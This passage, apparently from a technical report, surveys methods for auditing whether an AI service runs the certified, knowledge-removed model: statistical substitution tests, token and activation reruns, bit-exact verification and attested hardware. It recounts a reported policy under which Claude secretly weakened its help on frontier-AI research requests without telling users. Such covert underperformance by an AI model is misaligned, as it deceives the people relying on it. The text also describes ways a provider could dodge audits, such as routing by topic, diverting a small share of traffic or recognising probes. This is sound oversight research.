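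If an auditor put WMDP's biology questions to Fable 5.2 through the ordinary app, Opus 5 might answer many of them, and the score would not be an accurate measure of either model. Through the API, the auditor would get refusals instead, unless they had turned on model switching. In either case, a low score would not show that Fable's weights lack the knowledge. The labels at least let a careful auditor see which answers to exclude.

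Anthropic didn't always provide labels for every topic. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes the policy in force when Fable 5 launched. The system card, a document released with the model, said that Claude would detect requests about developing frontier language models and limit its effectiveness on them without telling the user. Anthropic argued that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and ready sooner. After an outcry in June 2026, the company called this the wrong tradeoff, apologised and made the switch visible.

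That policy was public, but nobody could tell whether it had affected a particular answer. A general notice like this is much less useful to an auditor than a label on each response, because it casts doubt on every weak answer without identifying which ones to discard.

### Testing one version and releasing another

In April 2025 Meta promoted its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick with a high ranking on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was different from the version it released for download. The released version later ranked far lower. Meta's announcement did describe the entry as experimental, but anyone who remembered only the name and the rank would have wrongly attributed that rank to the released model.

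A developer can make a similar mistake without gaining anything from it. Anthropic's own tests at first failed to reproduce the Claude Code problems of 2026. One of its remedies was to have more staff use the exact public build instead of the version for testing new features.

### Why providers keep changing things

Providers have good reasons for most of these changes. OpenAI updated GPT-4o partly to make better use of feedback and fresher data. DeepSeek said its new architecture let it serve more people at lower cost. Global routing keeps a service available when one region is full, and a redirect from a retired model keeps old programs from breaking.

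Of all the changes a provider might make to a served model, safety fixes are the hardest to object to. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's chatbot, Grok, could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of American state attorneys general demanded corrective action. xAI had to change the system, but Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which contained the fix, so a regulator couldn't easily check that the fix had worked. Giving each version its own permanent name, as Anthropic says it does for its weights, would allow quick repairs and still leave a record. Customers would have to move to the new name, though, and some would stay on the faulty version until the provider withdrew it.

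A provider could also deceive customers by charging for a large model and running a cheaper one under the same name. None of the incidents here is known to involve such deception, and Ristea and Mavroudis stress that ordinary maintenance is enough to leave a name attached to a different system from the one that was tested. A careless update, a routing bug and a deliberate substitution can all look the same to a customer, because in each case the answers get worse and the name doesn't change. Statistical tests on the answers can sometimes show that a model has changed, but not whether the provider meant to hide it.

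## Can users detect a changed model from its answers?

Users who can only send prompts to a hosted model and read its answers can often tell when a different model is behind the service. They need reference answers known to come from the right model and a statistical test, because language models choose words partly at random and even the right model rarely gives the same long answer twice. The tests work well when a provider has swapped a large model for an unrelated one, but they are weaker when the substitute is closely related to the claimed model. For a removal certificate, the most worrying substitute is the model as it was before the removal, which is very closely related to the certified one.

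### The test and its two errors

Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same probability for the service. The null hypothesis is that they match:

H₀: Q(y | x) = P(y | x) for the prompts x that the auditor uses.

The auditor collects answers from both and calculates the p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if H₀ were true. If the p-value is below a chosen level α, usually 5 per cent, the auditor rejects H₀ and reports a mismatch.

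A false accusation occurs when the auditor rejects H₀ although the provider is honest, and α is supposed to cap how often that happens. A missed substitution occurs when the models differ and the auditor fails to reject H₀. The test's power is its chance of catching a given substitution, and it usually grows with the number of answers. A pass means only that the auditor found no difference with those prompts and that many answers, so it doesn't prove that the models match.

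For an open-weight model, the auditor can get reference answers by running the published file. When a reseller serves a closed model, the developer's own service can provide the reference. When the developer serves the closed model itself, nobody outside the company has an independent reference, but an auditor could save the certified checkpoint's answers on the day of the audit and compare later answers with them.

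### Comparing whole distributions

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask both models to continue 25 short Wikipedia passages, about ten times each. They compare two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token (a word or piece of a word). Call that count k. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy or MMD, is

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 E[k(p, q)],

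where p and p′ are separate answers from the reference, q and q′ are separate answers from the service, and E is the average. If the two models are the same, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. It rises when answers from one model resemble each other more than they resemble the other model's. To judge whether an observed value is too large to be chance, the auditor can pool all the answers, shuffle the labels "reference" and "service" many times, and see how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large.

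With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against compressed and watermarked models. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They accepted either number format, and 11 services failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's services failed every test. When asked to continue a passage about a book of interviews, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B gave the same publisher and year in all three printed samples, while Meta's weights gave varied answers. By this measure, Perplexity's version was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

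The rank-based uniformity test of Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, needs only one answer per prompt from the service:

1. The auditor sends the service a prompt and keeps its answer.
2. The auditor runs the reference model on the same prompt, typically 100 times.
3. A score for each answer reflects how far down the reference model's list of likely next tokens the chosen tokens were, on average and on a logarithmic scale.
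4. The auditor records where the service's answer falls among the reference answers. If it scores higher than 63 of 100 and ties with none, its rank is 0.63.
5. The auditor repeats this for many prompts and tests whether the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should if the models are the same.

The prompts can be ordinary user questions, which makes the audit harder for a provider to spot. Zhu and colleagues found that their test caught more substitutions than the MMD test for the same number of requests. But the test needs the reference weights, and according to *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), one audit of 100 requests requires generating 10,000 answers locally. An auditor who has the weights can also recompute individual answers, as in *DiFR* (2025).

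Ventor-QTest reports both average and extreme deviations, because an average can hide occasional large errors in a service that is usually right. The average comes from 600 single-token requests spread over 12 fixed prompts, and the extremes come from 20 separate runs of 500 tokens. Wu and colleagues tested six outside hosts of a DeepSeek model, with DeepSeek's own service as a control. The control passed, and all six hosts failed on the average. Alibaba's cloud had by far the largest average deviation but unremarkable extremes, while DigitalOcean had the second-smallest average and the largest extremes. The test can't show whether a host changed the weights, the number format or the software, so a failure is a reason to investigate, not proof that the host replaced the certified weights.

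### Fingerprint questions

Another approach identifies a model from its answers to a few chosen questions. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, use as few as eight questions and identify 42 model versions with over 95 per cent accuracy. *Invisible Traces* (2025) explains that the method favours questions that different models answer differently and that one model answers consistently whatever its settings. According to *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026), the questions include knowledge questions, safety-related requests and prompts in mixed languages. A trained classifier then matches the answers to a known model. A provider who learns the fixed questions can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one.

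Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, generate new questions for each model about numerical facts at the edge of what it knows. The model keeps giving one specific answer to each question, sometimes a wrong one, that other models give less often. Common facts don't distinguish models because most models know them, and a model asked about something very obscure may guess differently each time. In a trial with four models, each repeated its own stored answers 84 to 93 per cent of the time, while the other models gave the same answers 44 to 79 per cent of the time.

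The auditor first measures how often the reference disagrees with its own stored answers and takes a cautious upper bound on that rate, p₀. If the service disagrees on k of n questions, the auditor calculates the chance of k or more disagreements at rate p₀ and accuses the provider if that chance is below 5 per cent. Fang and colleagues caught all 155 substitutions that a provider might make to save money or trouble, and raised no false alarms in 16 tests of a model against itself. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, excluding the cost of preparing the questions.

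They also tested 28 services on six platforms that resell access to other companies' models, and seven failed. Answers from the genuine Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed from its stored answers 1.3 per cent of the time. Answers from one reseller's "Sonnet 4.6" differed 43.8 per cent of the time. Another reseller's version passed, with answers that differed 5.4 per cent of the time.

### Choices between tools

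Many models now act as agents, calling software tools to send email or book meetings. Some services return only the tool call, without any text to compare. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the choice of tool as evidence. The auditor gives a model several tools that do the same job, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo mail, and makes a neutral request. The tools are listed in random order with descriptions of similar length, so the choice mostly reflects the model's own preference. The auditor repeats each of 20 such situations 50 times and compares how often the model chooses each tool with how often the reference model does.

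The test separated all 630 pairs of different models it was tried on. When hidden instructions were added to an honest service, the test raised a false alarm 7 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the MMD test and 53 per cent for the rank test. Hidden instructions easily change a model's wording but change its choice of tool less often.

### Substitutes that resemble the original

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried to evade the tests then available. They trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their 8-bit versions. Accuracy stayed close to 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing, although similar classifiers in earlier work had told unrelated models apart about 98 per cent of the time. Asking a model to identify itself revealed at most its family and developer, and a hidden instruction to claim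 to be Llama usually worked. Compression barely changed benchmark scores.

The MMD test did poorly too. On smaller models, its power against 8-bit compression stayed below 20 per cent, well under Gao and colleagues' median, which also covered 4-bit compression and watermarking. The test did better on larger models, but it was no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version.

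Cai and colleagues got the best evidence from log probabilities, which give the likelihood the model assigned to each token. But four of the 11 providers they checked in March 2025 returned none, and the rest returned them for at most 20 candidate tokens. They concluded that no software test available to users was both widely applicable and robust against a determined provider, and looked to trusted hardware instead.

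Later tests have made part of this out of date. A test published in November 2026 detects 4-bit and 6-bit versions almost every time, under conditions that affect what a certificate can guarantee.

### When an honest provider changes a setting

*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of the same name. It studies coding agents, where the provider may legitimately change the hidden instructions, the sampling settings or the amount of reasoning. The researchers served Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, honestly in nine such configurations and ran six existing tests against it. The MMD test, the rank test and IRIS wrongly flagged every configuration with reasoning switched off. KBF gave false positives in 67.5 per cent of audits under one reasoning setting. The deployment variants in KBF's own main trials did not include this kind of change.

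When Lu and colleagues tested AgentProv, it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of honest services even in their default configuration. Wang and colleagues had found no false positives in 36 tests comparing a model with itself. Lu and colleagues had to rebuild AgentProv from its description, which may explain part of the difference. They suspect that its threshold doesn't account for ordinary variation between sessions.

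Collecting more answers makes this problem worse. If the null hypothesis is "this model in its default configuration", an honest service with reasoning switched off violates it, and a large enough sample will detect the difference. When Lu and colleagues applied such a null hypothesis to their evidence of how the agents worked, the false-accusation rate rose from 23.7 to 37.0 per cent as the audit grew fourfold.

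Tolerating small differences does not solve the problem, because honest services differed from the default more than some altered models did. Lu and colleagues measured how far each service's behaviour lay from the default, in standardized units. Honest services in three authorized deployments had median separations of 4.6 to 13.5. Three derivatives had medians of 1.7 to 3.1: the official 4-bit version, an edit that preserved the model's behaviour, and a copy whose refusals someone had removed. A tolerance wide enough to accept every honest service caught none of these derivatives.

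CertClaim instead makes the authorized deployments part of the claim. A claim is a pair (M, G), where M is the model and G is a finite list of configurations. Each entry fixes the sampling settings, reasoning mode, provider's instructions and number format. The auditor records how the genuine model behaves in every configuration g on the list, compares the service with each, and gets a p-value p_g for each. The auditor accuses the provider only if

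max over g in G of p_g ≤ α,

which means that no single authorized configuration explains the evidence.

The evidence CertClaim uses includes how the agent moves between reading, editing and testing code, how many calls it makes, and how it answers separate probes. All of this evidence has to match the genuine model in the same configuration. For example, CertClaim would not pass a compressed substitute that works like the genuine model with reasoning on but answers the probes like the genuine model with reasoning off. A test that matched each kind of evidence separately would pass it. For the 4-bit Qwen served in an authorized configuration, requiring a single matching configuration raised detection from 66.7 to 100 per cent.

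Lu and colleagues summarize accuracy with the AUC, the area under a curve that plots catches against false alarms at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen audit of a substitute looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen audit of an honest service. A coin flip scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. CertClaim averaged 0.992 over 18 combinations of model, software and tasks. AUC doesn't depend on the auditor's threshold, so a test with a high AUC can still accuse too many honest providers. The last column below therefore counts the combinations in which the observed false accusations were compatible with the promised 5 per cent limit.

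| Test | Size of one audit | Average AUC in CertClaim's trials | Limit on false accusations held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing, Gao and colleagues | 200–250 requests | 0.734 | 1 of 18 |
| Rank-based test, Zhu and colleagues | 100 requests, 10,000 local answers | below 0.77 | 0 of 13 |
| LLMmap, Pasquini and colleagues | 3–8 requests | 0.726 | 11 of 18 |
| KBF, Fang and colleagues | 105–681 questions, up to ten per request | 0.762 | 12 of 18 |
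| AgentProv, Wang and colleagues | 1,000 requests | 0.747 | 0 of 18 |
| CertClaim, Lu and colleagues | six coding sessions plus probes | 0.992 | 18 of 18 |

CertClaim did worst on merged models, which blend the claimed weights with a sibling's, scoring an AUC of 0.877. It also depends heavily on its probes to catch the closest derivatives. When a simulated provider recognized half of one set of probes and answered them with the genuine model, detection fell to 15 per cent for the 4-bit version and 10 per cent for the behaviour-preserving edit. Providers may recognize the coding tasks too. After seeing ten leaked audits, a simple text classifier picked out at least 99.6 per cent of audits that used invented tasks, but at most 1.1 per cent of those that used real issues from software projects.

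A removal certificate could use the same kind of list, with a stricter rule for inclusion. Lu and colleagues base their lists on public information, such as the developer's recommended settings, and include official 8-bit versions of open-weight models. Compressing a model can bring removed knowledge back, so a certificate should list a number format only if the auditor has tested the removal in that format.

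### When only some requests go elsewhere

A provider can also use the substitute for only a share of its traffic. If it sends a random 1 per cent of sessions to another model, the chance that 100 random checks all reach the certified one is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If a substitute model answers 1 per cent of queries, an auditor would need 299 checks for a 95 per cent chance of encountering it at least once. If it answers 0.1 per cent, the auditor would need 2,995 checks.

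This assumes that the auditor can recognize a substituted session on its own. The distribution tests instead pool many answers, which dilutes the signal. If a share π of answers comes from another model R, then Q = (1 − π)P + πR, and the definition of the MMD gives

MMD(P, Q) = π² · MMD(P, R).

At a share of 20 per cent, only 4 per cent of the original signal is left, which fits the collapse that Cai and colleagues saw. At a share of 1 per cent, only 0.01 per cent of the signal is left.

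Newer tests work well when the substitute model answers a large share of requests. KBF reaches 95 per cent detection only once a budget substitute answers 15 to 34 per cent of requests, or a substitute in the same class as the original answers 22 to 55 per cent. CertClaim, using its smallest audit, caught 71 to 100 per cent of cases in which a quarter of the traffic was diverted. These results give little evidence of how well either test would detect a substitute that answers 1 per cent of requests.

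A provider who wants to save money gains little from diverting 1 per cent of its traffic, so the weakness hardly matters for pricing fraud. It matters more for dangerous knowledge, because someone seeking a particular answer may need only one session with the wrong model. A provider can also route requests by account, region or topic instead of at random, and an auditor outside the affected group can then run any number of checks without reaching the substitute model. Anthropic's published practice of sending flagged biology requests from Fable to Opus 5 is an example of routing by topic, which Wikipedia prompts would be unlikely to reveal.

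### Telling the certified model from its parent

Suppose a developer removes hazardous knowledge from a model, gets a certificate for the edited version, and then serves the unedited parent by mistake. Good unlearning preserves the model's other knowledge and abilities, so the two models may differ mainly on the removed subject. General probes, such as continuing Wikipedia passages, choosing email tools or fixing code, would then reveal little difference. This is an inference, since none of the substitution tests above tried to tell an unlearned model from its parent.

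CertClaim's trials offer some indirect support. Removing a model's refusals is also a narrow edit, and the MMD test did worse than chance at telling the edited model from the original, even after Lu and colleagues recalibrated the test for every authorized deployment. For the behaviour-preserving edit, the agent's actions on coding tasks distinguished the models with an AUC of only 0.578. The full test caught both edits, but with the help of probes that an outside auditor of a closed model could not use, because they need the published weights.

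Token counts cannot distinguish a certified model from its parent if unlearning changed only the weights, because the counts depend on the tokenizer, which stays the same. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) identified the family of an unnamed model by comparing how many tokens different services counted in the same text, but two versions from that family, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, both matched the unnamed model's counts.

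But edits affect more of a model's behavior than their makers intend. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model briefly on computer code and could still detect the change from its Wikipedia continuations more than half the time. They noted that this might matter for unlearning. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning directly in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* and found that a simple classifier can recognize an unlearned model from its text, even when the prompts are unrelated to the removed subject. This is the best evidence against the inference, and it suggests that an auditor who has answers from both versions could train a classifier to tell them apart. A developer could supply the parent's answers during the audit. A method that did less damage to unrelated behavior would presumably leave fewer such traces, so the cleanest removals may be the hardest to confirm this way.

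Questions about the removed subject are probably the best way to detect a changed model. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) could tell which examples a model had unlearned with up to 99 per cent accuracy. An auditor could put hazardous-knowledge questions to the live service. If the parent answers 60 per cent of a multiple-choice set correctly and the certified model 27 per cent, 100 questions are plenty to distinguish them, because either score would typically vary by only about five points by chance.

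The provider can recognize WMDP's published questions, however, and send only those to the certified model, so the auditor would need new ones. If the auditor had access to the parent, it could use KBF's method to generate questions from the parent as the reference model. Even new questions fail where a filter blocks the whole subject, because the auditor gets the same refusal whichever model is running.

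## Can an auditor who holds the weights check the answers?

An auditor with a copy of the certified weights can rerun a logged request and compare the result with the answer the user got. A rerun gives evidence about each token of a single answer, whereas black-box tests look for patterns across many answers. Anyone can run this check on an open-weight model. For a closed model, the auditor who signed the certificate could keep a copy of the weights or run them on the developer's computers, and everyone else would have to trust the auditor's report of the result.

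Checking an answer is faster than generating it. A model generates one token at a time, with a separate pass through the weights for each. The auditor already has the finished text, so they can run the prompt and answer through the model together and get its prediction at every position in a single pass. According to *DiFR*, this often processes tokens three to five times as fast as generation.

### Why two honest runs can differ

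Sampling is random, but the auditor can reproduce it with the seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws. Rounding is harder to reproduce. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three numbers in the 16-bit format FP16: a = 65504, b = −65504 and c = 1.

(a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1

a + (b + c) = 65504 + (−65504) = 0

In the second line, b + c should be −65503, but FP16 numbers of that size are 32 apart, so the computer rounds the sum back to −65504. A language model adds up long lists of products, and the result depends slightly on the order in which they are added.

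A graphics processor (GPU) splits each long sum among its cores. The split depends on the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, and on the batch size, the number of requests processed together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes most of the variation in output to batch size, because it changes with how many other people are using the service. The lab asked a Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

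The hardware can also change the result. Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two short lists of numbers and got 0 on an NVIDIA L40S GPU and 0.0020 on an NVIDIA A100.

Changing one token can change every token after it, so an auditor who generated a fresh answer and compared the texts would accuse honest providers. To avoid this, the auditor can feed the provider's own answer into the model and judge each token given the provider's tokens before it.

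### Token-DiFR, step by step

*DiFR* describes a check called Token-DiFR that tolerates rounding differences:

1. The provider and the auditor use the same seed and the same sampling method. In the usual method, the model gives each possible token i a score ℓᵢ. The software adds random noise gᵢ, which the seed determines, multiplied by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ.
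2. The auditor runs the certified weights over the prompt and answer and calculates these totals at every position. The highest total belongs to t̂, the token that the certified model should have chosen.
3. The auditor compares t̂ with t*, the token the provider returned, by calculating δ = z(t̂) − z(t*). If the tokens are the same, δ is zero. If two tokens were almost tied and rounding tipped the balance, δ is small. If the certified model would hardly have chosen t*, δ is large.
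4. The auditor caps each δ, so that a few freak tokens don't dominate, and averages over many tokens.
5. If the average exceeds a threshold, the auditor reports a mismatch. The threshold comes from honest runs on trusted machines.

Honest providers and auditors agreed on more than 98 per cent of tokens. Token-DiFR distinguished a 4-bit version of a model from the 16-bit original with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, about the length of one ordinary answer. An auditor who needs to avoid false accusations would want more text. When restricted to thresholds that accuse at most 1 per cent of honest batches, the AUC on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the study's three models, was 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000 tokens. Compressing only the KV cache, the model's stored data on the conversation so far, took several thousand tokens to detect.

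The shared seed makes the check hard to evade. A simpler check, which uses no seed, measures how improbable the answer's tokens are, on average, under the certified model. In one experiment, a simulated provider ran a 4-bit model and adjusted the temperature until this average matched the expected value. The simpler check then did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR, which uses the seed, still caught the substitution.

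At temperature zero the noise disappears, so the auditor needs no seed and no help from the provider. In November 2025 the researchers used this method to check five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 prompts each. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit format it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template, which probably explains much of their deviation, so a large deviation did not necessarily mean worse weights. A dishonest provider could also pass by using the right model only for requests at temperature zero.

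The study didn't compare an unlearned model with its parent, and the two may differ mainly on the removed subject. But an auditor with the logs can rerun conversations about that subject, where the parent should state facts that the certified model would rarely produce.

### Compressed records of internal values

Token-DiFR gets no information from a token when both sides choose the same one. The model's internal numbers, called activations, differ a little even then, so a record of them is much more sensitive. A full record would be too big, since the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B alone produces 8,192 bytes per token.

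*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the 128 largest activations from the last layer, once every 32 tokens, because rounding disturbs large values least. It encodes their positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. The auditor recomputes the activations, counts how many of the 128 have a different exponent (the part of the number that gives its rough size), and compares the remaining digits.

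Honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents, while a hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67 and a different model at least 125. TOPLOC made no mistakes with the limit set at 38, but Ong and colleagues chose that limit after looking at these error statistics. They found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit versions, and they expect slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect. This weakens removal certificates, because unlearning can also change the weights only slightly.

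Activation-DiFR compresses the activations with a random projection instead. Both sides use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P, which turns a long list of activations a into a short list f = Pa. The auditor calculates its own short list f̂ and measures the distance ‖f − f̂‖. Random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances, so lists that were far apart stay far apart. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999, and the records were 25 to 75 per cent smaller than TOPLOC's for the same accuracy. The provider has to modify its software to save these records.

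Neither kind of record shows which model wrote the text. A provider could get a dangerous answer from the uncertified parent, run the certified model on the finished text, and submit genuine activations. Token-DiFR would expose this, because the certified model would not have chosen those tokens with that seed. *DiFR* recommends combining the two checks for critical uses.

### Exact matching

A tolerance for rounding also gives a cheat some room. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which studies audits of proprietary models, found the errors in the common 16-bit format bfloat16 too large for a meaningful guarantee about answers. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, removes the tolerance. This June 2026 work shows that ordinary serving software usually gives results identical to the last bit if the auditor knows five facts about the run:

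- the GPU model
- the exact weights, in the number format the provider used
- how the provider divided the model among GPUs, both for reading the prompt and for writing the answer
- the versions of the software, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at every step

The first four rarely change while a service is running, and the fifth adds one whole number per step to the log. If a batch mixes requests still being read with requests being answered, the provider must also log each request's length and status.

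The auditor doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor and tested it against three generations of NVIDIA hardware: Ampere (A100), Ada Lovelace (L40 and L40S) and Hopper (H100). On parts of a small Qwen model, it reproduced every intermediate value when the GPUs used the CUTLASS kernel library. With NVIDIA's standard library, one mismatch remained, in an H100 calculation with a very short input. Badash and colleagues had already reproduced matrix multiplication exactly for the same three generations. Cankaya's program also covers the other operations in a layer and ran one complete model on the A100.

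Some runs can't be repeated exactly. Certain kernels for integer-compressed weights let the GPU's cores add their results in whatever order they finish. Cankaya traced the varying output of Kimi-K2-Thinking to this. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that four of 20 repeated GPU runs gave different tokens for the same input, and that the responsible kernel could not be identified. An auditor should therefore confirm that a provider's setup gives repeatable results before treating a mismatch as evidence of cheating.

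Where exact matching works, the auditor no longer needs a threshold or hundreds of tokens. The provider saves a digest of one set of activations from late in the calculation, and the auditor checks whether their own digest matches. Almost any edit to the weights should change the digest, so the auditor should be able to tell the certified model from its parent on any subject.

The auditor can also judge each request separately, so an average no longer hides a small amount of diverted traffic. Running 3,200 random checks a day would very probably catch a provider who misreports 0.1 per cent of requests. For a large model, Cankaya estimates that these checks would need about three server processors for the raw arithmetic, and at least ten times as many to imitate the GPU's rounding.

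Providers could make the auditor's job easier by using kernels whose results don't depend on batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab used such kernels, all 1,000 of its answers about Feynman were identical, but a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, have adopted this approach. The results still depend on the type of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) aims to fix this with kernels that give identical bits on different GPU generations. As *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out, two programs can each be repeatable and still give different results, so a certificate would have to name the program as well.

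Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, runs models without floating-point numbers. Integers give the same sum in any order, and a 106-billion-parameter model produced identical bits whether it ran on one machine or across three. The method isn't faster than ordinary serving, and it converts the weights to a new number format, so an auditor would have to retest the knowledge removal on the converted model.

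### What the auditor needs, and who could supply it

| Needed for the check | Who could supply it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Certified weights | The public release, or the developer under a confidentiality agreement | The copy may not match the certificate's digest |
| Full prompt, including hidden instructions and search results | The provider; users can confirm only their own part | The provider may leave out an instruction |
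| Seed and sampling settings | The user or auditor, in the request, if the service allows it | The provider may ignore them or use a private sampling method |
| Hardware, software and batch sizes, for exact matching | The provider | An honest mistake looks like cheating |
| A log of all traffic | The provider, with receipts held by users | The provider may leave out some requests |

The seed should be fixed before the provider answers. Otherwise the provider could try seeds until one made its desired answer look like the certified model's choice, which would be easy for a one-token reply to a multiple-choice question. The auditor must also be able to repeat the sampling method. Many services generate answers faster by having a small model draft tokens that the large model accepts or rejects. *DiFR* outlines a check for this method but does not test it, and the provider would have to log how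 it chose each token.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of this a service could record routinely. The customer signs a request that fixes the software, the type of GPU, the sampling settings and the seed. The operator returns a signed receipt with digests of the request and the answer, and publishes an encrypted copy of both. Anyone can challenge the answer within a set period, and a group of verifiers then decrypts the request inside protected hardware, reruns it and checks that every byte matches. Any audit of real traffic risks exposing private conversations, and the encryption and protected hardware limit who can read them. Operators put up a deposit, which they lose if the check fails.

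The log of all traffic is the hardest item to guarantee. An auditor who picks requests at random from the provider's log cannot pick one the provider left out. Users with receipts could check that their own requests are in the log, but someone who got a dangerous answer from an uncertified model has no reason to report it. Cankaya mentions growing interest in network taps, which would monitor everything that enters and leaves the servers. Someone other than the provider would have to install and guard them inside the provider's data centres.

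## What can trusted hardware prove about the served model?

An auditor who reruns answers depends on the provider for a complete log. A trusted execution environment (TEE), often called an enclave, produces evidence while the provider's machine is answering. It is isolated even from the host's operating system and administrators, and a user can check its signed report remotely, without a copy of the weights. The report is good evidence about the software, but it is evidence about the weights only if the software checks them when loading them.

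### From start-up to the first prompt

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which the enclave is a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys the host never has, and detects attempts to tamper with that memory. The protection also extends to recent NVIDIA GPUs, the chips that do most of a language model's calculations.

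Remote attestation is the procedure by which a distant user checks what is running in an enclave. Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the documentation for an encrypted service from the AI company Cohere, sets out the sequence:

1. As the enclave starts, the platform measures (hashes) the firmware, the kernel at the core of the operating system, the settings and the program that will run the model.
2. The enclave generates a pair of encryption keys. The private key stays in its protected memory.
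3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurements and ties them to the public key. It signs with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The GPU supplies signed evidence of its own.
4. The user's software, called the client, checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates. It then compares the measurements with reference values, which are the values that the approved software should produce.
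5. The client checks that the report is recent. One way is to send the enclave a random number that has to reappear in the report, so that an old recording can't pass.
6. If every check succeeds, the client encrypts the prompt with the enclave's public key and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The measurements accumulate in registers. Measuring a component changes a register's value from R to H(R ‖ H(component)), the hash of the old value joined to the component's own hash. Software can update a register this way but can't set it to a chosen value, so a provider who starts altered software can't restore the expected measurement afterwards.

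Tying the key to the report also prevents the provider from showing a genuine report from one machine and answering from another, because the second machine could not read the prompt. Cohere lets copies of a service share keys, but according to its *Encryption & Key Management*, an enclave shares them only with other enclaves that have passed attestation.

Cohere publishes its approved reference values in signed releases, records them in a public log, and says that anyone can rebuild the open-source software and compare the results. The client program downloads these releases, so if Cohere approved a new configuration, its customers' software would presumably accept it too, without anyone breaking a rule. That is reasonable for a privacy service, but the reference values for a removal certificate should come from the auditor. Otherwise, the provider could replace the certified system with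 an approved but untested one.

### Weights loaded after start-up

A report covers only what the platform measured. Weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes, and the program usually reads them from disk after the enclave has started. A provider could start the approved software, obtain a valid report, and then load the model as it was before the removal, and every check in the list above would still succeed.

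To prevent this, the provider has to put the digest of the certified weights into the measured settings, and the measured program has to hash the weights it loads and refuse any that don't match. The report then shows which digest the enclave expected and which program checked the weights. Someone still has to read the program to confirm that it refuses the wrong weights, so Cai and colleagues want it to be open source, although the weights can stay secret. For a closed model, they treat the public name as an alias for one digest, and users can confirm that the digest has not changed.

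The program also has to guard against a host that swaps the file after the check but before loading. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in enclaves, describes a production system that does this. The system packs one exact version of a model into a read-only disk image, divides the image into four-kilobyte blocks, and builds a Merkle tree over them. The tree's root goes into the kernel's start-up settings, which the platform measures. Whenever the serving program reads a block, dm-verity, a standard part of Linux, checks it against the root and returns an error instead of the data if it doesn't match.

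The tree adds about 0.8 per cent to the size of the image. Loading a model from a fast disk takes about 80 per cent longer with the checks, in the worst case where every block has to come from the disk. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, the checks add no overhead because the program no longer reads the disk.

For an open-weight model, anyone can repeat the packing and compare roots. The owner of a private model can publish the root alone, and users can then confirm that they get the same weights every time without seeing them. An auditor would have to include this root in the certificate, since it differs from both the digests of the original files and a root computed over the tensors. The image also contains the model's configuration files, so comparing roots would catch changes to those too.

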